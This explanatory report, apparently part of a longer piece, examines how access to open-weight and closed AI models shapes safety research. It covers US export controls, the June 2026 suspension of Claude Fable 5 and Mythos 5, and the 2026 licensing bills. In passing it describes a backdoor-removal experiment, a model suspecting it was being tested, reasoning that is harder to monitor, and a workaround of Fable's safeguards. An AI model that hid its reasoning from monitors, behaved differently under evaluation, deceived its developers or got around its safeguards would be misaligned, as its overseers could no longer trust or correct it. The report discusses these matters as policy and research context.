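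The review attributes BERT's popularity partly to its early availability, strong performance and suitability for many questions. So access may shape what people study, as it did when laboratories had only NIDA's cannabis. But convenience also matters, since many researchers kept using BERT, which was small and familiar, when newer open-weight models had been available for years.

According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, recent growth in the use of open-weight models came from Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, while use of Llama and Mistral fell between 2025 and 2026. After statistical adjustment, Chinese open-weight models appeared in 37.1% of papers with authors at Chinese institutions, but in only 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Papers in the second group used other open-weight models about twice as often as Chinese ones. Scientists outside China therefore depend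 less on Chinese weights than the overall trend suggests, although Goodfire chose Qwen models for both of its studies.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that current closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research and for evaluating and comparing models. The point about interpretability is hard to dispute for research done outside the developer. The claim about evaluation and comparison looks too strong, because AISI's hacking tests produced a useful comparison from outputs alone.

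### The work inside the companies

Developers do much of the leading interpretability research on their own models, so a law that stopped companies from publishing weights wouldn't affect it. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team said it had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now looks for misbehaviour that Claude doesn't put into words and investigates the causes of incidents.

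The team also has a reason for urgency that applies to outside researchers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, researchers who see only outputs will learn less from each new model, while those who can read internal activity may lose less information. White-box access would then become more valuable just as the most capable models were available only to their developers.

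In-house research benefits outsiders when companies share their methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and finished versions of the tool for popular open models. Companies can also benefit from methods developed on open models. Shone and Dunlap were both at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme, yet they used open-weight models for their experiments on hidden behaviour. This is some evidence that open weights are useful even to people with ties to a developer.

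But access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee insight. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team also gave up on ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of practical problems. Henry quotes their admission that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. The Hugging Face break-in involved all of these. Investigators with full access to the model could have studied its internal activity, but they might still have learned little from it.

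### Whether findings carry over to newer models

An open-weight model is a good substitute only if what researchers learn from it also holds for the closed model they care about. In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Martian argue that it usually does, as part of a case for requiring developers to release small companion models.

Their best evidence concerns steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, in models of different sizes. They found a vector that disabled the backdoor in a model with half a billion parameters, then translated it for models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion. In these larger models, the trigger went from working almost every time to working less than 5% of the time. Another team moved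 vectors from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked as well as vectors made for that model.

These results are encouraging, but frontier models are much larger than 8 billion parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues also cite evidence that models with up to 70 billion parameters represent words in similar ways. They expect vectors to carry over to models of that size and even to models ten times larger, but the steering experiments they cite don't test this.

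Cammarata says his team at Goodfire found similarly understandable neurons in open-weight models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. If so, a method for reading neurons may also work on much larger models. It may take more work, however, because an explanation that a person can check in a small model could involve many more neurons in a large one. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model needs for each word to keep its prediction error within 2.9% of normal. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose about twentyfold, from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Over narrower ranges of size, it rose about sixfold in Qwen3 and only 1.4-fold in IBM's Granite.

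Small models also lack some of the behaviour that researchers need to study. A laboratory can't study how a model conceals a long plan if its open-weight model can't carry one out. For research on the most worrying abilities, a substitute needs to be capable as well as similar.

### What outside researchers miss

Estimates of the capability gap vary with the test and the date. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI, based on the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI measures general ability with a single index that combines many tests.

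| Source | Ability measured | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking | Those released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | The most capable since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

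AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it didn't tune its tests to bring out their full ability. It also treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. Its estimate doesn't cover how soon open-weight models will match the jump in hacking ability that AISI saw in April 2026 in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, rated Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models.

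For questions about models in general, such as whether unlearning removes knowledge, outside researchers may have to wait only several months for a suitable open-weight model. This delay is short compared with those in drug research, but during those months a new ability is least understood and only the developer can look inside the model. Laboratories also need enough hardware and expertise to run a large open-weight model.

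Waiting for a comparable open model doesn't help researchers answer questions about a particular closed one. GLM-5.2 performs about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but a different company trained it, and the two models could reach the same score through different internal processes. Studying GLM-5.2 therefore can't establish why Claude suspected that it was being tested.

The gap also depends on current policy. It stays at several months because companies keep publishing the weights of better models. If a government banned publication above some level of ability, open-weight models would stop at that level while closed models kept improving, and outside researchers would fall further behind every month.

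## Export controls on AI models: the 2025 rule and the June 2026 order

The United States has twice used export law to restrict AI models. In January 2025 the government issued a rule on the weights of the largest closed models, then withdrew it four months later. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for every customer. Export law can apply even to a researcher who never sends anything abroad.

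### How an export can happen inside a laboratory

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies and universities may send to other countries. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, even releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national within the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign national is broadly anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including students and researchers on temporary visas.

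Suppose a developer gives a laboratory in California the weights of a closed model, and those weights are on the government's control list. If a Canadian doctoral student there opens the file to study how the model recalls that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, the laboratory has made a "deemed export" of the weights to Canada, even though she and the file are still in California. If the rules require a licence for Canada, the laboratory needs one before she starts, while her American colleague can work without one. Whether access counts as a deemed export depends on the researcher's nationality, whereas a DEA registration depends mainly on the researcher's qualifications, project and premises.

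Whether export controls apply also depends on what counts as a release. BIS said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that reveals nothing about the underlying technology. Giving someone a model's weights is probably a release, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. Someone with black-box access doesn't receive the weights.

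Two exclusions keep much of academic science outside export control. The first, in section 734.7 of the regulations, covers published technology and software, which anyone may obtain and pass on. A student of any nationality can therefore download an open-weight model such as GPT-2 without a licence.

The second exclusion, in section 734.8, covers fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions on the work for proprietary or national security reasons. If the California laboratory invents a new way to interpret neurons, it can explain the method to foreign colleagues before publishing it.

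However, this exclusion covers only the results of research, not the controlled technology used to produce them. The laboratory could discuss its findings with the Canadian student but might still need a licence to let her open the weights file. If the developer had supplied the weights on condition that it could block publication, the findings could lose their protection too. Export law is therefore more likely to restrict interpretability research on closed models than on open-weight ones.

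Export controls may also cover the results of some safety tests. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that information needed to make a controlled item is itself controlled, whether a person or an AI model wrote it. Testers try to get this kind of information out of a model to learn whether it can help build a weapon. If they succeed, showing the answer to a foreign colleague could be a deemed export. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) warned that regulations intended to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making them more likely.

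### The January 2025 rule

The Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last week in office. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created the first entry for model weights on the export control list. The entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining a thousand trillion operations a second, would need nearly four months to do that many.

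Exporting such weights to any destination required a licence, with an exception for some transfers. The new entry required no licence for closed models below the threshold or for open-weight models of any size. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*, a law firm's guide to the rule, says the wider framework was meant to keep chips and models from countries such as China while letting approved companies and low-risk countries have them.

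The government exempted open-weight models partly because the regulations already excluded published information. Officials also judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks at the time, since the best open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objected that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside export control. The objection has merit if the aim was to keep capable models from China, because anyone there could download whatever an American company published.

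The exemption, though, preserved nearly everything that outside researchers used. They could still download, alter and share open-weight models, and few had ever held the weights of a closed frontier model. The burden would have fallen mainly on developers and any laboratory that persuaded a developer to share those weights.

Critics worried more about broader controls. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup Not an Overhaul* argued that American universities and laboratories depend on foreign talent and international collaboration, which sweeping, ambiguous controls could disrupt. Allies that found American policy unpredictable might start building AI separately. Just Security argued more narrowly against extending controls to open models. Developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, defeating the purpose of open access, and the controls would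 do little about misuse by Americans. These are good reasons to keep the exemption for open models, but they don't show that the 2025 rule itself would have harmed much research.

On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, so its effects were never observed. The administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation". The withdrawal removed the planned list entry for weights. When the same administration wanted to restrict a model a year later, it had no general rule to apply and wrote to the company instead.

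### Eighteen days in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invited AI developers to let the government examine certain models before anyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that participation was voluntary and that a classified threshold determined which models were covered.

A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was available to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use AI to find and fix security flaws.

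On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a government licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter as an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a particular company. The letter also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

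Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Simon Willison, a programmer, had a script that sent Fable a greeting about once a minute that evening. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). Anthropic's other models kept working.

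| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12–26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26–30 | No customers | About 100 approved American organisations, including their foreign staff |
| From July 1 | The public | Approved American organisations, while Anthropic sought wider access for its partners |

The letter gave no specific reason. Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around some of Fable's safeguards, and they feared that hostile users would do the same to carry out cyberattacks. The government also objected to Anthropic's response. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said officials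 had asked the company, without giving details, to withdraw Fable within 90 minutes.

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the problem narrow and said that withdrawing models over such flaws would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested less capable models, including some from competitors, and reported that they could do what Fable had done in Amazon's report.

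Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, while Anthropic said it exposed none that were unique to Mythos. Anthropic was more specific, naming the models it used for comparison, but it had an obvious interest in the result. The company also says that Commerce's own testing centre found both the original and the revised safeguards extraordinarily strong.

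The government began to ease the restrictions on June 26. In a second letter, Lutnick said that appropriate safeguards were in place for certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos. Organisations listed in an annex to the letter no longer needed a licence for their foreign employees, and Anthropic no longer needed one for its own. Everyone else still needed one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter left the restrictions on Fable unchanged.

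On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, computing power for its tests and faster warnings about serious flaws in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also added a safeguard that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but refused harmless programming requests more often.

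Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) described the government's handling of frontier AI as "recurring flip-flopping". According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the June 12 order. He said the law didn't require them to.

### Whether asking a model a question is an export

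The 2025 rule covered model weights, but the June order also covered people who only sent questions to a model. Harvard Law Review doubts that Commerce had the power to extend controls to those people. One regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, including China and Russia, yet his order barred citizens of every foreign country. He also cited a law that permits interim controls on emerging technology, but Commerce still had to show that using Fable involved an export.

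For a foreigner inside the United States, that meant Commerce had to show a release of technology. Its best argument may rest on distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them. If enough answers can reproduce some of a model's abilities, perhaps giving access to the answers amounts to releasing the technology.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing Fable's answers to object code. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code for the computer to run. An expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, though it's slow and difficult. The regulations still exclude object code from the deemed export rule. If the chance of reconstruction doesn't make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make an answer from Fable a controlled release.

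That seems convincing for an ordinary user, though less so for one who sends millions of questions to copy the model. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that the government could instead treat an individual answer as controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any dangerous answers.

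Legion, which makes AI tools for legal work, challenged the order in court on June 23. Members of its software team in Canada had lost access to the models, SC Magazine UK reported. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

If only access to weights can count as a release, export law mostly affects the few researchers who have a closed model's weights. If access to a model's answers can also count, the government could require a licence before a foreign student asks a closed model a question, even for a study she intends to publish.

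### What safety researchers lost

Nobody seems to have published an account of how the order affected particular alignment or interpretability projects. But its terms make clear who lost access, and the effects would have varied a great deal between groups.

Researchers who worked with open-weight models could carry on as before. Those who tested closed models lost Fable for 18 days but could still use Anthropic's earlier models and those of other companies. That would have been only an inconvenience for many experiments, but a study of Fable itself could not use another model. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) describes developers whose automated work stopped partway through, and a laboratory running a long series of tests would have been interrupted in the same way. It might also have had to restart the series in July, because the new safeguard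 changed which requests Fable refused.

Anthropic's foreign employees were worse off because the order barred them from both models for two weeks, interrupting any white-box research they were doing. An American on the interpretability team could legally keep working on Mythos while a British colleague couldn't. The June 26 letter gave foreign staff access to Mythos but not Fable, though Mythos was probably enough for most research because the two share an underlying model.

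The June 12 order also covered foreign governments, with no exemption for the UK's AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. AISI was one of the organisations best placed to look for flaws in the safeguards. Although the order was meant to deal with a possible flaw of this kind, Anthropic would have needed to obtain a licence before AISI could continue its work.

The approved list did little for independent research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that it covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic described those who regained access as organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Many belonged to Project Glasswing, which includes "well-known tech companies and institutions", according to Hiru News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to trusted US organizations*.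 Some of them may do safety research, but press accounts don't indicate that any organisation was approved for that reason.

As reported, neither letter offered a separate route for researchers. The only general way around the ban was an individual licence, which Anthropic had to apply for under the June 12 letter. A psychiatrist who wants to study psilocybin can apply to the DEA herself and contest a refusal. A researcher who wanted to study Fable would have had to persuade Anthropic to apply on her behalf during a dispute over whether anyone could use the model.

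Even an approved organisation could lose access, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fiona Phillips, a lawyer at Marks & Clerk, told SC Magazine UK that export controls on goods such as semiconductors generally set out restrictions in advance so that businesses can plan. The June order came with little notice. It lasted a small fraction of the 95 days that the R Street Institute gives as the average wait for DEA approval, but nobody could have known on June 12 how long it would last. A laboratory considering a year-long study of Fable would have had to allow for a ban that might last a week or indefinitely.

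RUSI distinguishes three groups that need access to frontier models: governments, independent evaluators who test for safety, and security experts who use models to protect their own systems. The June 26 letter gave access to some government agencies and many defenders, but evaluators had no category of their own. Creating one would also require deciding how much access they need. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" without defining it, though EU law publicly sets out the AI Office's powers to evaluate models and appoint independent experts to help.

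Other developers faced similar screening without an export order. The day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios reported that OpenAI had said the government's reviews weren't sustainable. Both OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a formal process instead of case-by-case decisions.

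### Weights that are already public

Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because it controlled access to the models. A company that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

In September, Joe Khawam, one of the lawyers who had warned about export rules and biosecurity, took up this problem in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Khawam (2026) argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints", meaning things that people still need and the government can still withhold.

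Model weights are hard to control after publication because copies spread easily and the regulations exclude published information. Controls could instead apply to the decision to publish or to the computing power needed to run a large model. Computing power has the advantage of depending on chips, which are physical goods. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, notes that export controls have historically worked far worse on software and data than on physical goods.

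Limits on chip exports would leave an American safety laboratory free to study any weights it could download, although a collaborator abroad might lack the hardware to repeat the work. A ban on publishing weights, which some of the 2026 bills in Congress would allow, would stop both from getting the model.

Such a ban would also bind only developers under American jurisdiction. During the June shutdown, some businesses switched to cheaper Chinese models, according to Capacity. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that the episode disproved the idea that America can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. Two weeks of disruption can't establish that much, but they did show that customers had alternatives. If American companies stopped publishing weights while Chinese companies continued, safety researchers in the United States could still study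 capable open models, but more and more of those models would be Chinese.

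## The 2026 bills to block or license models, and the dispute over open weights

The Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 in June 2026 under export law that may not have given it the power to do so. Members of Congress have since proposed three bills that would directly authorize the department to block dangerous models. One of them would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The bills' effect on safety research depends mostly on how they treat published weights and the people who download and alter them.

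### Voluntary reviews

Formally, a developer can still release a model without asking anyone's permission. The executive order of June 2 set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A White House framework released in August reportedly exempts American companies' open-weight models.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 suggests that a voluntary review can be hard to refuse. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes the company's announcement that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release. The think tank sees this clearance as formalising government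 approval of frontier models. No licensing law required OpenAI to wait, but the Commerce Department had just shut off a competitor's models.

In early December the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI newsletter Transformer.

It isn't clear who in the government makes these decisions. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) asked the administration which legal powers it meant to use and which officials would judge a model's risk. The letter named seven bodies that might have a role, from the Commerce Department to the National Security Council. One was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. *Check Before Launch*, a paper from the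 think tank Third Way that calls for mandatory reviews, says CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models systematically.

Under informal approval, the threshold for review is classified, so a laboratory that plans to study a new model can't tell whether the government will delay it, for how long, or whom to ask.

### Three bills

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first serious proposal to replace this arrangement, a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it was harmful on balance because it would override so much state law.

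Seven weeks after releasing the draft, its sponsors introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, called that pace fast for Congress on any subject. The bill, H.R. 9925, had six sponsors from both parties and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

By September, senators were working on their own draft, which would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two days after that article appeared, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to the Senate to ask for more: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation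 (ARI, 2026) published the letter, and the signatories included FAR.AI, which does safety research. Yet the coalition did not ask the Senate to protect academic research or researchers' access to models, and a law could meet all its demands while leaving university laboratories worse off.

Members of Congress put forward three bills at the end of the year. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and then a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills.

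| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens before release | The developer must get approval | Government evaluators test the model, which must meet federal safety standards | Outside organisations evaluate the model, but there are no binding federal safety standards |
| Who does the testing | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the company | Independent organisations |
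| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Support | Democratic | Both parties | Democratic |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities and require a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. That liability could discourage developers from publishing weights, even though the bill wouldn't forbid it, because they can't supervise a model that runs on someone else's computer. The effect would depend largely on whether developers stayed liable after someone else altered the model.

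The outline also included civil penalties and emergency powers for use against what Jacobs called a "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The emergency powers would start almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months.

The MONITOR Act's approval requirement is more like the FDA's approval of a medicine than a DEA registration, because it applies to a product that a company wants to release. A laboratory that downloaded an approved open-weight model might not need its own permission. Models still awaiting approval are a harder case. Drug law lets researchers test an unapproved drug under an IND, and a licensing law for AI needs an equivalent, or outsiders won't be able to examine a model until the government has already decided whether to approve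 it. Hashim and colleagues don't mention a research exemption in any of the three bills, but their comparison is short and focuses on the powers over developers.

### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a detailed example of how such a law could affect research. It covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the 2025 export rule, and places heavier duties on developers with higher revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. For a "very large" one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

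| Question | Answer in the July text | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission? | Nobody, though large developers must file a yearly statement and pay a fee | 4(k) |
| Does publishing weights count as release? | Almost certainly, because "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy or modify | 2(8), 2(20) |
| Is a university that fine-tunes a model a developer? | Unclear | 2(11), 2(12) |
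| Is there a research exemption? | Silent on universities, but sharing a model mainly so that others can develop or evaluate it isn't deployment | 2(8)(B) |
| Is there a deadline for decisions? | 30 days to decide a challenge to a provisional order, and 14 days to answer a request to lift any order | 8(j)(1), 8(g)(3) |
| Is there an appeal? | Yes, to the Commerce Department and then to a federal court in Washington | 8(j), 8(k) |

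The yearly statement resembles a DEA registration but is much less demanding. It identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and doesn't need government approval. No university is likely to meet the spending threshold for a large developer anyway.

Many of the models that interpretability researchers use are also well below the computing threshold. A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words and word pieces) in the training text. For Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, that is roughly 7 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. The Act lets the Commerce Department raise the threshold but not lower it, so a small model would stay exempt even if better training methods made it dangerous.

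The clause on sharing a model could help researchers a good deal, because a developer could give a laboratory the weights of an unreleased model to evaluate without triggering the duties that come with deployment. The clause only covers sharing for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating such model". A team that tests whether a model conceals its aims is plainly evaluating it. But Cammarata's study of whether neurons have one main function used a particular model to learn about language models in general, so a cautious company lawyer might decide that similar work on a closed model fell outside the clause.

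The Act would also require every very large developer to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to check whether the developer was managing catastrophic risks. The organisation would report at least every six months, and the developer would have to give it access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed. The organisation could subcontract work to specialists, such as a university interpretability group. The group would have to accept the same rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest as the organisation, and it might not qualify if it takes money from AI companies.

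These audits depend on regulations that the department would have 180 days to write. The duty to hire an auditor begins no earlier than a year after the department licenses its first auditor, so late rules would delay the audits. Missing rules have already held up the HALT Fentanyl Act's reforms for drug researchers. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, by contrast, don't depend on new regulations.

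### When a university fine-tunes a large model

Fine-tuning a very large open-weight model could accidentally make a university a frontier developer under the Act. A laboratory might spend a few thousand dollars training such a model to deceive its users, to test methods of catching the deception, and then publish the altered weights with its paper. The fine-tuning would use a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations, but the Act counts the operations in "the original training run" as well as any fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

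If the laboratory inherits the original company's total, its altered copy is a frontier model and the laboratory has arguably trained it. If the clause counts only what a single developer did, the laboratory is far below the threshold. The sponsors' summary, Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), counts the original run and any later substantial modification without saying that one developer must have done both, which slightly favours the first, stricter reading.

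Other drafters have been clearer. A model statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball explicitly defines anyone who fine-tunes an existing model as the developer of the fine-tuned one. On a related question, an earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal treated open-source release as deployment. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would have required the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before marketing them.

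A university that did count as a frontier developer would have little paperwork. When it published the weights, it would have to post a report on the model's intended uses, languages, restrictions and any risk assessments. It would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, but the Act excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior".

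A violation could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day, and this part of the Act sets no lower maximum for universities or small laboratories. Even if the Attorney General never sued one over a late report, a university's lawyers could reasonably advise against publishing the weights, or against fine-tuning models of that size at all. The Act could therefore discourage research while imposing hardly any licensing burden. Congress could prevent this by specifying whose computation counts.

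### Emergency orders

The July text would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model if developing, deploying or using it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as evading the developer's control or giving someone help that isn't publicly available with a biological weapon.

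A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and can last up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the department must show adequate evidence and hand over the information it relied on. If the Secretary then issues a final order, it lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. A developer that disobeys an order faces civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately disobeys could go to prison for up to ten years.

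Anthropic had far less protection in June, when it received a letter that gave no specific reason or end date. The Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like Lutnick's, since an official could give a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

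Researchers would gain less from these safeguards than companies would. Only the developer can ask for a hearing or apply to have an order lifted, so a laboratory that lost access halfway through a study would depend on the developer to contest the order. However, the Secretary may limit an order to particular people, purposes or channels of access. He could stop public use of a model while letting safety researchers continue, although the Act doesn't require him to consider doing so.

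An order could also stop the work needed to understand the danger. Unless the Secretary provides otherwise, it covers later models trained in substantial part on the blocked model's "outputs, weights, or internal representations". That description fits many interpretability tools, including probes and the translation tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built. If an order suspended all internal use, the developer's safety team might need an exception to investigate the fault. The Secretary must describe any corrective action that would remove the risk and could add an exception then, but putting one in the statute would be safer.

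The main weakness for open-weight models is timing, because once the weights are public, the Secretary can slow their spread but can't withdraw the model. An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. A website that kept distributing the weights for the developer might well be bound. A student or a criminal who had independently downloaded them a month earlier probably wouldn't be, and the criminal would presumably ignore the order anyway.

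This gives regulators a reason to decide before publication, as the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would allow. It also gives them a reason to be stricter with open-weight models, because they can't undo a mistaken approval once the weights are published, as they could with a closed model. Even a licensing law that didn't mention open weights could therefore lead officials to approve fewer open-weight models, and much of the harm would fall on outside researchers.

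### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic has proposed a much weaker blocking power. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to stop a model and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

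Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now, because it would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe.

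Hashim does think the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its provisions on company security, models that escape containment, and automated AI research. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, told critics that the draft's language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

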